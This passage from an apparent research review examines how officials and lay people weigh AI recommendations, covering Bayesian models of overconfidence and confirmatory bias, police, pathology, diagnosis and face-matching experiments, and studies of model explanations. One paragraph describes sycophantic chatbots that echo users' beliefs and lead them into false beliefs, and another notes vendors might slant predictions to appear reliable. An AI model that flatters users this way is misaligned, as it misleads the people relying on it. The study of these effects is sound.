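The town is now the better choice, because she should switch whenever she is less likely to be right than the system, and here she is right 60% of the time and the system 70%. But she believes she is right 80% of the time, so she again estimates a 63% chance that the motorway is correct and drives there. On average, the system will contradict her in 46 of 100 calls. It will be right in 28 of those and she will be right in 18, so by never switching she makes ten fewer correct decisions. She reasons about the system as she did before, and the whole loss comes from overconfidence in her first judgment.

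Overconfidence also distorts what she learns about the system over time. Suppose the system is good and she is right 60% of the time. They will agree on about 58 of 100 calls. Because she overestimates her own accuracy, she expects 74 agreements from a good system and 50 from a useless one, so 58 suggests to her that the system is useless. If she applies Bayes' rule to those 100 calls, her estimate of the chance that the system is good falls from 50% to below 1%. An officer who knew she was right only 60% of the time would raise that estimate to about 78% from the same record. Unless the overconfident officer finds out which road the robbers took, experience makes her more certain that a good system is useless. This fits research that *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites, in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

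The calculation also assumes that the officer and the system make unrelated mistakes, which may be false if the system was trained on earlier officers' decisions. Lu and Yin warn that people who judge models by agreement will rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers slant their reports towards readers' beliefs to look reliable, and a company selling prediction software to a police force could be tempted to slant its predictions in a similar way.

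The extreme case is a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with whatever its user believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even someone with no confirmation bias will become overconfident if she treats such a chatbot's replies as independent evidence. Knowing about the tendency is only a partial defence. In simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), ideal reasoners who knew that their chatbot might be sycophantic still drifted into false beliefs more often than those with an impartial one, even when the chatbot gave only factual information. A risk score is less likely to be skewed toward an official's opinion, since the model usually has no access to it, but this could still happen if her own assessment of the case is one of the model's inputs.

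### Misreading contrary evidence

The overconfident officer at least understands what the system recommended. Rabin and Schrag model a person who sometimes takes evidence against her view as evidence for it. They call this confirmatory bias, and their model works as follows:

- One of two hypotheses, A or B, is true, and the person starts out thinking them equally likely.
- She receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ, somewhere between 0.5 and 1.
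- Once she thinks one hypothesis more likely, she misreads any signal against it as a signal for it with probability q. She always reads supportive signals correctly.
- She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using the signals she thinks she received, and doesn't know that she has misread any.

If q is zero, she is an ordinary Bayesian. If q is one, the very first signal settles her opinion for good.

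Suppose she has come to favour the wrong hypothesis. The next signal will seem to support it if the signal is truly misleading, which has probability 1 − θ, or if it is correct and she misreads it, which has probability qθ. When three quarters of signals are correct and she misreads half of those that contradict her, the total is:

(1 − 0.75) + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

So although 75% of the signals point to the truth, 62.5% of them seem to her to support her mistake. If she starts with an open mind, she has about a 13% chance of becoming permanently convinced of the wrong hypothesis. This can happen whenever q, the chance that she misreads a contrary signal, is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which is one third in this example. If q is lower, she eventually finds the truth.

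A person who misreads evidence against her belief is more likely to keep a wrong belief when the evidence is weak. In the model, if about 55% of signals are correct, and she begins 60% sure of the wrong answer and misreads a third of the signals against it, she has nearly an 80% chance of never giving it up. This is discouraging for an official whose first belief is a stereotype and who learns little about how her cases turn out. More reassuringly, the hypothesis a person favours in the model is on average more likely to be true than false, so her usual fault is being too sure of it.

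When the system recommends the town, the sensible officer's confidence in the motorway falls from 80% to 63%. A second, independent source of the same quality that also pointed to the town would lower it to about 42% and change her mind. If the biased officer misreads the system's recommendation, her confidence in the motorway rises to 90%.

Rabin and Schrag note that people are less likely to show confirmatory bias when evidence is clear, such as answers to a multiple-choice test, than when it needs interpretation. An official is unlikely to misread a road name, but a middling risk score or a long case file leaves more room for bias. Rabin and Schrag also argue that their results would be much the same if people overlooked contrary evidence instead of misreading it, which seems more plausible when the evidence is a plain recommendation on a screen.

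A person can come to trust evidence that agrees with her more through steps that each look reasonable. Suppose a caseworker distrusts a father who then misses an appointment. Given her distrust, she might fairly suspect that he is avoiding her. But if she then counts the missed appointment as a further reason to distrust him, she has used her initial distrust twice. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) call this "double updating" in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* and show that it can push people's beliefs further apart even when they see the same evidence.

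### Telling the explanations apart

A sensible officer, an overconfident one and a biased one may all drive to the motorway when the system recommends the town. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how confident each officer was before she saw the recommendation, how accurate she and the system usually are, and where the robbers went. In the table, each officer starts out 80% sure that the robbers went to the motorway, and the system, which is right 70% of the time, recommends the town.

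| Officer | How often she is right when she feels 80% sure | Her average confidence in the motorway after the recommendation | How often the robbers are on the motorway in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, and knows her own accuracy | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| Sensible but overconfident | 60% | 63% | 39% |
| Misreads half of contrary recommendations | 80% | 77% | 63% |

The overconfident officer's problem shows up in her first judgments, before the system is involved. The biased officer's first judgments are fine, but she changes her mind too little when the system's prediction contradicts them. A real officer could easily have both problems.

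An officer may also change her mind too little simply because she underestimates the system's accuracy, so researchers should tell her how accurate it is or ask what she believes. If she accepts that it is right 70% of the time, a single disagreement gives her little reason to change her opinion of the system as a whole.

An officer can reasonably trust one recommendation less than another from the same system. Suppose everyone knows that the system is right 90% of the time, and the officer is 80% sure of her own judgment and is right 80% of the time when she is that sure. The system is then right in 97% of the cases where it agrees with her, but in only 69% of the cases where it contradicts her. She should follow it either way, but it is sensible for her to trust the contrary recommendation less. Even unbiased people will therefore report a gap in trust when a questionnaire asks about "this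 recommendation", so the gap alone is poor evidence of bias.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a benchmark for decisions. The benchmark is the score people would get if they used the information they had to choose the human or the AI, whichever had the better expected result. By this standard, an officer who rejects a recommendation has made a mistake only if following it had the better expected result, given what the officer knew at the time. To find out whether wishes also play a part, researchers have to separate what people want from what they expect. Thaler did this by fitting each message to the participant's own estimate.

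Outcomes are the hardest data to obtain outside an experiment. A court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have offended if released. Without a measure of accuracy, even a clear result can be hard to interpret. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people who spent longer forming their own opinion were less likely to let the AI change it. They may have become attached to their answers, or thought harder and had better reasons to keep them.

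## Experiments where advice confirms or contradicts the decision-maker

In several experiments, professionals trusted a model more when it agreed with them. It is less clear how often disagreement changed their decisions, or whether they were right to resist the model's advice. Few experiments both record people's first judgments and score the results against a correct answer. The Dutch police experiment with the fleeing robbers did neither, although it comes closest to the work of a front-line official.

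### Dutch police and fleeing suspects

Selten and colleagues invited about 400 street-level officers to take an online survey in 2021. Their analysis covers 124 officers, who completed 294 scenarios between them. Besides the cash machine robbery, the officers read about two burglars who fled north on a scooter with a German number plate, and about an attacker who stabbed someone and drove off east in a red car. In each scenario, they saw a map with two locations, and a mock AI system recommended one.

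The researchers had interviewed police officers to learn which location their colleagues would expect. The expected location was the motorway entrance for the robbery, the fastest route to the German border for the burglary, and a spot on a main road to the east for the stabbing. The system recommended either the expected location or the other one, and gave either a one-sentence reason or none, both at random.

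Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, for instance by judging whether the system had used the correct information. The table shows the average ratings, with the number of scenarios in brackets.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation contradicts what officers expect | 4.73 (72) | 4.98 (90) |
| Recommendation matches what officers expect | 5.26 (56) | 5.25 (76) |

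Selten and colleagues found that officers trusted recommendations that confirmed their own judgment 0.377 points more than those that contradicted it (p = .003), after adjusting for officers who answered several scenarios. Officers trusted both kinds, since even the contradicting recommendations scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The paper's conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought therefore overstates the result. Even an unbiased officer would lose some trust in a system that contradicted her.

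The estimate of 0.377 may be too high or too low. Among officers who saw no explanation, those who received congruent recommendations reported more trust in technology generally than those who received incongruent ones (5.60 against 5.03). If this difference arose by chance in random assignment, it inflated the gap in trust between the two kinds of recommendation. Selten and colleagues suggest that the congruent recommendations may themselves have raised these officers' opinion of technology. Among officers who saw explanations, general trust in technology was nearly equal, and the gap in trust between the two kinds of recommendation was only 0.27 points.

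The researchers used the interviews to decide which recommendations were congruent, and never asked the officers for their own choice before showing the recommendation. When officers rated how well each recommendation fitted their own judgment, the expected location scored only about one point higher than the unexpected one on a seven-point scale. Some of the officers whom the system supposedly contradicted must have agreed with it, which would shrink the measured gap.

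### Did the police follow the advice?

Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it (p = .045), but the link was weak. The published coefficients imply that the chance of following it rose from about 52% at a trust score of 4 to about 63% at a score of 6. At that rate, the 0.377-point gap in trust would change the chance by only about two percentage points.

Congruence could also have affected the officers' choices directly, whatever they said about trust. But Selten and colleagues do not report how often officers followed each kind of recommendation, so they provide only weak evidence for their claim that officers *follow* congruent advice more.

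The same coefficients imply that officers followed the system in about 58% of scenarios overall. If they had ignored it and gone to the expected location at least half the time, they would have matched its recommendation in at most half of the scenarios. So the advice probably changed some choices, though it is hard to say how many.

A fifth group of officers chose a location without any recommendation, and their choices could have shown how much the recommendation changed officers' decisions. Selten and colleagues left this group out of their analysis because it did not help to test their registered hypotheses. If, for example, 90% of the group went to the motorway, compared with 60% of the officers whom the system sent into town, the recommendation would have changed the choice of about three officers in ten. If only 60% of the group went to the motorway, the recommendation would have changed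 nothing on balance.

The scenarios also had no right answer, since the researchers never specified where the suspects went. An officer who rejected the system's advice may have shown good judgment or missed an arrest. Selten and colleagues take their findings to mean that officers can correct a faulty system, and that a biased officer will be hard to correct with a fair system. Both conclusions are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them because it had no standard for calling a recommendation faulty or an officer biased.

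### One-sentence explanations

The explanations raised trust by about 0.13 points on average, which could easily be chance (p = .328). The margin of error runs from a small loss of trust to a gain of 0.40 points, slightly more than the estimated effect of congruence, so the experiment does not show that explanations are useless. Explanations ought to help most when a recommendation contradicts the decision-maker. Average trust did rise by a quarter of a point in that case and not at all when the recommendation was congruent, but the difference between the two cases was too uncertain to count as a finding (p = .42).

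The explanations were also rather poor, and a dispatcher would need better ones to change an experienced officer's mind. The explanation for choosing the motorway was that robbers often flee by motorway, which officers already knew. The explanation for choosing the road into town was that the suspects could not then escape into town that way, which describes what a roadblock does but gives no reason to expect the suspects there.

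### Psychologists who made a diagnosis first

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, established what participants thought before they saw any advice by asking mental health professionals and psychology students for a preliminary diagnosis based on a description of a patient. A mock AI system then recommended how to triage the patient, meaning how urgently and where to treat them. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more inclined to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of recommendations that did not match.

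Participants rated how likely they were to accept the recommendation, but they may have overestimated how firmly they would resist a system in a busy clinic, or how readily they would go along with it. The study also measured agreement with the system, not accuracy, so a sceptical expert may have been protecting a good diagnosis or a bad one. Bashkirova and Krpan suggest, much as the police researchers do, that practitioners could correct faulty recommendations. To show that, an experiment would need to include recommendations known to be wrong.

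### Pathologists with a model that was sometimes wrong

Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If they overestimate it, a genetic test may miss a mutation because the sample contains too little tumour DNA. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than fifteen years' experience, to make this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again while seeing a real AI model's estimates. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers had the experts' first estimates and knew the correct answers from checked cell counts.

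Rosbach and colleagues were looking for *false confirmation*, in which a model repeats a person's mistake and so reinforces it. They describe earlier research on doctors assessing ear infections, which suggested that this is common. Almost none of those doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two thirds of all the errors. These errors don't show that the doctors reasoned badly, since a doctor has little reason to change a diagnosis that a second opinion supports.

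The pathologists even seemed to give the model more weight when its error matched their own. Rosbach and colleagues estimated this weight at 0.60 when the model's estimate was close to the pathologist's initial estimate, and 0.43 when the two differed by more than 15 percentage points. They interpret the difference as confirmation bias.

However, the researchers' choice of cases could produce much of this difference by itself. They kept only cases in which the pathologist's final estimate was still wrong by more than 5 points. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 40%, a pathologist first estimates 70%, and the model estimates 42%. The case drops out of the analysis if she adopts the model's figure, but stays in if she moves only to 60%. The analysis of contradicting advice therefore excludes cases in which pathologists were right to follow it and did. This doesn't happen with agreeing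 advice, because the researchers kept only cases in which the model was also wrong, so a pathologist who adopted its figure remained wrong.

The same filter affects a simpler measure of how far the pathologists moved towards the model, but the difference on that measure was still small, at 0.55 for agreeing advice and 0.49 for contradicting advice. Confidence differed more clearly, averaging 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5 when the model agreed with the pathologists and 3.24 when it did not. All of these final estimates were wrong, so the higher confidence was misplaced, though it may also have arisen because images on which people and models agree look easier.

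*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined the opposite danger, that the model would lead pathologists to abandon correct answers. Its sample and procedure match those of the earlier paper, so the two appear to describe one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence. On average the model helped, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown.

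The results looked worse when Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 judgments, pathologists moved their estimate to the other side of 25% to agree with the model. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 judgments in which a pathologist gave up a correct answer after wrong advice by all 560 judgments, and report an automation bias rate of 7%. This understates how often pathologists made the error when it was possible, because in many of the 560 cases the model was right or the pathologist was already wrong. But some of the 38 changes may have nothing to do with the model. Experts disagree widely on this task, and a pathologist who judges an image again after two weeks may well give a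 different answer without any advice. No group repeated the task without the model, so the experiment can't separate the model's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

The countdown seems to have made pathologists rely on the model more, whatever its estimate. Under time pressure, their acceptance of its advice was less closely linked to whether it agreed with them. Rosbach and colleagues had expected the opposite, that hurried experts would cling to their first opinions. In the later analysis, pathologists abandoned correct answers equally often with and without the countdown (19 times in 280), but their average error in those cases was larger with it (28 points versus 19).

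### Lay people choosing a diagnosis

Members of the public changed their minds much more readily in a recent experiment on self-diagnosis. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people, mostly under 35, eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice, supposedly an AI system's, then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one and gave a brief reason, and participants chose again. Each participant heard four recommendations of each kind, in random order.

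When the system contradicted participants, they changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. They took nearly twice as long to decide after a contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a strong confirmation bias, but the difference in switching is better evidence of deference, because someone who always obeyed the system would switch only when it disagreed. They acknowledge this and base their argument partly on confidence, which rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence from disagreement as she gained from agreement.

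That argument overlooks what happens when people switch. Suppose a participant gives diagnosis A a 50% chance and diagnoses B and C 25% each. She thinks the system is right 60% of the time, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to name either of the other two. If it recommends A, her confidence in A should rise to 75%:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.75

If it recommends B, the chance of B becomes:

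(0.25 × 0.6) ÷ (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.50

She should now switch to B, with the same 50% confidence in her answer as before. Her confidence rises sharply after agreement and doesn't change after disagreement, even though she has weighed both recommendations correctly. She has lost confidence in A, but the experiment did not ask people who switched how they now rated their first choice.

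Participants who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost 0.36 points of confidence on average, much less than the 0.96 points that others gained from agreement. This may reflect some bias, but those who kept their diagnosis may also have had better reasons for it or thought less of the system. The researchers wrote the cases themselves without medical training and did not score answers for correctness, so we don't know whether the 148 switches made the diagnoses better or worse.

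### Faces that a system has already judged

Passport officers and detectives sometimes have to decide whether two photographs show the same person after seeing a facial recognition system's decision. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, simulated this by labelling pairs of faces as the same person or different people. Most labels were correct. In three experiments, people matched faces less accurately when the label was wrong, even though the researchers had asked them to disregard the labels. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike two faces were and found that seeing an earlier decision swayed their ratings too. Some volunteers thought the decision came from a computer and others thought it came from a person, and decisions they attributed to a person could also bias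 them.

In experiments like these, participants see the verdict before they have formed an opinion. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can count errors, but they can't observe anyone changing her mind. A wrong label may lead some participants to stop looking carefully and others to notice different features. Both effects would count as influence, but they aren't quite the same as having one's own opinion contradicted.

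People also fail to make full use of a system that is right. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed participants the real output of a system that judged every pair of faces correctly. No participant matched its perfect score, though they could have done so by always following it. Seeing only the system's verdict, without its similarity score, made them more likely to declare a match and overconfident about difficult pairs. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people often missed the system's errors, overruled many of its correct verdicts, and did worse than the system would have done alone.

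An algorithm's confidence scores can affect how closely people think a face matches a suspect's without affecting whom they accuse. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 members of the public a robbery suspect's photograph next to photographs of three men whom a system had supposedly picked out. None of them was the suspect. The researchers randomly assigned the three men "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the man with the 98 as looking most like the suspect (4.21 on a seven-point scale) and the man with the 84 as looking least like him (3.20). But the scores made no difference to whom participants named as the culprit, and each man received about a third of the accusations.

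Background information had roughly the opposite effect. Participants most often picked the man with a record of similar crimes, but the information had a weaker effect on how alike the faces looked, and that effect could have been due to chance. Perhaps a criminal record gives people a reason to suspect someone, whereas a score of 84 still sounds like a good match. The contrast is weak evidence, because only 14% of participants passed the attention check that the researchers had planned to use. In the task with the scores, three quarters of participants accused an innocent man, even though they could have answered "none of them".

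A supposed human expert can have a similar influence. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short videos in the style of security cameras, each followed by a face to recognise. Before some decisions, participants were told that a "super-recogniser", someone with an exceptional memory for faces, had judged the face to be a match or not. When the person was in the video, being told that the face matched made participants faster, more accurate and more confident. Being good at recognising faces did not protect people from this influence, but only one participant was good enough to count as a super-recogniser, so we can't conclude much about experts from this result.

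### Comparing professionals with lay people

The table sets out what the main experiments could measure.

| Experiment | People | First judgment recorded? | Results scored against a correct answer? | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | Police officers | No | No | Trust |
| Bashkirova and Krpan | Mental health professionals and students | Yes | No | Trust and stated acceptance |
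| Rosbach and colleagues (both papers) | Pathology experts | Yes, two weeks earlier | Yes | Estimates and confidence |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Lay people | Yes | No | Decisions and confidence |
| Fysh and Bindemann | Observers matching faces | No | Yes | Decisions |
| Stewart and Kukucka | Lay people | No | Yes | Perceived likeness (scores), decisions |
| Curley and colleagues | Lay people | No | Yes | Decisions and confidence |

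The lay people switched diagnoses 46% of the time, while the pathologists seldom crossed the 25% line to agree with the model. This difference can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the tasks also differed. A person choosing among three unfamiliar diseases has less to base a decision on than someone looking at a tissue sample. The pathologists' figure also includes all the cases in which the model agreed with them.

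Comparisons within an experiment are more informative, and they suggest that experience makes people less likely to change their minds. Rosbach and colleagues estimate that pathologists with more than fifteen years' experience gave the model about 0.18 less weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those with under five years. They also cite a study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid contradicted it. The psychologists who claimed expertise showed the same tendency in their ratings.

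As with the patrol officer, whether this resistance is useful depends on how accurate the expert is compared with the model. Being a professional doesn't guarantee accuracy. In research that Stewart and Kukucka review, professional face examiners had an average error rate of about 30% on simulated facial recognition tasks.

Suggestion can also sway trained professionals. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled a fingerprint database's list of possible matches. Examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared first and identified it as a match more often, whether it was one or not. In another experiment, examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

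Advice that matches a person's own judgment seems to raise confidence among both professionals and lay people, which may matter even when the decision stays the same. A caseworker who is surer of a wrong judgment because a model's prediction matches it has less reason to ask a colleague to review the file.

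## What transparency about the model does to trust and use

A common proposal for correcting misplaced trust is to tell officials more about the model. European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions by algorithms. Supporters hope that officials who see how the model made a prediction will accept sound predictions and question unsound ones. In experiments, explanations have often changed how much people trusted a model or followed it, but they have rarely helped people tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

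### What an official can check

*Transparency* can mean several kinds of information about a model. A police force that wants to tell the patrol officer more about the system that recommends roads has at least five options.

| Kind of transparency | Example | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | The system picked the right road in 70% of past robberies | Whether it usually does better than she does |
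| Confidence for one case | It gives the town road a 55% chance this time | Whether this recommendation is a strong one |
| Access to code or rules | The force publishes the program | Whether it uses information it shouldn't, if she can read code |
| Global explanation | Time of day and distance to the motorway matter most in general | Whether it leaves out something important, such as roadworks |
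| Local explanation | It chose the town because a camera recorded the car turning that way | Whether that reason is true and fits this case |

An officer on the way to a robbery has no time to read a model's code, so access to the code mostly helps auditors, journalists and defence lawyers. A stated accuracy figure is quick to read but doesn't show her which recommendations are wrong. People can still use it, instead of how often the model agrees with them, to judge whether the model is worth following, as participants largely did in Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment.

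Most research on explanations studies local explanations, which list how much each feature of a case contributed to the prediction. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, describe the two most popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, using a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team.

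Suppose a model gives the average defendant a 30% risk of reoffending. For a particular defendant, the prediction rises to 50% given only his earlier arrests, 40% given only his youth, and 70% given both. His arrests add 20 points if considered first and 30 if considered after his youth, so SHAP gives them the average, 25. His youth adds 10 or 20 points, an average of 15. Together they account for the 40-point difference between his predicted risk and the average defendant's.

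A judge could use this explanation to discover that one of the arrests belonged to somebody else. She might also object to counting the defendant's youth against him. But the explanation doesn't show that 70% is the right figure, because it describes the model and not the causes of crime. If the model greatly exaggerates the importance of arrests, SHAP will explain the bad prediction just as clearly.

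### When explanations raise trust

An explanation can restore trust after an unwelcome result, but adding more detail may undo the benefit. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) begins with a university class in which some students had harsher markers than others. The students were relieved when their instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when he published both the original and adjusted grades.

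Kizilcec tested the same sequence in an online course where students marked each other's essays. He randomly assigned 103 students to see their final grade alone, the grade with a paragraph explaining how an algorithm had corrected for harsh and lenient markers, or the grade and paragraph with the individual marks and their adjustments. The table shows the students' average trust on a scale from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the one students had given themselves.

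| What students saw | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after other grades |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and individual marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation closed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but showing the individual marks reopened it. The gap closed partly because trust was lower among the other students who saw the explanation. Kizilcec suggests that the marks confused students or drew their attention back to the bad result. The experiment is too small to establish how much information is best, since the published statistics imply only 15 to 20 disappointed students in at least two of the three groups.

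The trust score combined students' views on fairness and accuracy with how well they understood the grading and whether they trusted their classmates to mark fairly. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better understanding rather than more trust. The paragraph also reassured students that the procedure corrected for bias, and described the method in technical terms that few of them could have checked.

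*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how explaining a government algorithm and giving access to it each affect citizens' trust, using two scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation raised trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official, but the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios. *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the research in China. According to FORRT's online atlas of replications, explanations again raised trust, but access mattered as well.

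The content of an explanation may matter less to trust than one would hope. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) found in two experiments that explanations in any form increased citizens' trust, and suggests that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an abstract that appears to describe the same research, reports that an explanation offering citizens another way to act had a "limited but real" effect among 1,005 participants. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) cites earlier work in which explanations that conveyed no information about a system produced about as much trust as real ones.

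A citizen who has lost a benefit deserves a reason even if it doesn't raise her trust, because she may need it to appeal. An official uses an explanation to decide whether to follow a prediction, and an explanation that reassures him could make that decision worse. The experiments on citizens may also be a poor guide to how officials react. Selten and colleagues, for instance, found no clear effect of one-sentence explanations on Dutch officers' trust.

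### A visible formula and a flat with three bathrooms

Showing people exactly how a model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports this finding from four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help.

The first experiment involved 1,250 people. Some saw a model that used two features of a flat (its floor area and number of bathrooms), some saw one that used eight, and others had no model. Among those with a model, some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers designed the models to give matching predictions on ordinary flats, so people received the same advice with different amounts of information about it.

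People who saw the two-feature formula became better at guessing what the model would predict. They also said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's, although the model was more accurate than they were and they would have done better by following it more closely.

The researchers then showed everyone an odd flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula overpriced it because it valued each extra bathroom at the full $350,000. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. This flat was invented, so it had no true price, but people who saw the formula also made larger errors in estimating the sale price of a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had similar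 results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of every flat before they learned that there was a model. Those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting its errors than those who didn't. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half received a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the errors less when there was no warning, but there was no clear difference when there was one.

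Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra information distracted people from the flat itself. This fits the results, although two features and their prices are not much to read. A formula may also make a strange prediction look justified, because anyone can follow the arithmetic behind it. The warning doesn't show which explanation is right, because people were both told what was odd about the flat and asked to take it into account.

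The participants were members of the public pricing flats, and experienced officials might notice an odd case more easily. The research also shows how seeing inside a model can help somebody with more time. The researchers could see how much the model added for each bathroom, so they knew how to construct a flat that the model would misprice. An auditor could use a benefits agency's formula in the same way to find claimants it is likely to assess wrongly.

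### Taking up the reasons that fit

Explanations can also teach people how a model weighs the evidence. While preparing their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed that people who had seen the two-feature formula began making estimates close to the model's predictions before seeing those predictions. This could be useful if the model is good, but Bauer and colleagues found that people learn selectively from explanations.

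In the first study, 607 members of the public decided whether to invest money with borrowers who could either repay it or keep everything. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI prediction, then judged the first ten borrowers again without help. Some participants also saw LIME explanations of the predictions.

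Participants were wary of the most competitive borrowers from the start, and the explanations encouraged this suspicion by showing that competitiveness lowered the model's estimate of repayment. When the model predicted that these borrowers would repay, participants who saw explanations rejected the prediction 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only predictions. In these cases, the group with explanations made the more profitable choice 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the group without them.

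Participants had also relied heavily on agreeableness, but the explanations showed that it hardly affected the model's predictions. They gave it less weight while they could see the explanations and went back to relying on it afterwards, but their increased suspicion of competitive borrowers persisted. Overall accuracy was 57.5% with explanations and 63.1% with predictions alone, and a similar difference remained after participants lost access to the AI.

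Participants may have erred partly by counting the same evidence twice. The model had already accounted for a borrower's competitiveness when it predicted that he would repay, so a participant who marked him down after seeing competitiveness listed against him was deducting for it again. A caseworker could make the same mistake if a model rates a family low risk overall but its explanation lists a missed appointment as a point against them. If she already distrusts the father, she may use the missed appointment as a reason to override the low score.

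In Bauer and colleagues' second study, 153 German property experts stated how much they thought a flat's location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to its price per square metre. They then estimated prices with no aid, with AI predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations, and stated their beliefs again. Predictions alone barely affected these beliefs, which changed by about €165 per square metre on average, the same as with no aid. Among experts who also saw explanations, the average change was €299.

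The experts' new beliefs moved about 50% closer to the explanations when these confirmed the direction of their earlier beliefs. For example, an explanation confirmed an expert's belief that a balcony raised the price if it also showed a balcony raising the price, whatever the amount. The difference came mainly from beliefs that experts held confidently, for which the estimated effect of a confirming explanation was about three times that of a contradicting one. For less confident beliefs, the difference could have been due to chance.

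Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because someone who reasons correctly should give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agrees with what she already believes. That is true only if she knows how reliable the explanations are. If she doesn't, their agreement with her beliefs is some evidence that they are good. The investment study is better evidence that selective learning does harm, because people's decisions became less accurate.

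What the property experts learned from the explanations also affected how they priced a flat in another market. The explanations covered flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, where prices were higher in areas with a larger share of Green voters. The experts later priced a flat in Chemnitz, a very different market in eastern Germany. On average, those who had seen explanations set a lower price than those who had seen only predictions when the Green vote was low (€3,140 per square metre compared with €5,141), and a higher price when it was high (€6,092 compared with €4,600). These averages are rough because each expert priced only one flat. The researchers found no clear change in accuracy.

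### Which words appear in colour

People's views on fairness also affect how they use explanations. Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer for each one. Six of its recommendations were wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labeled three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

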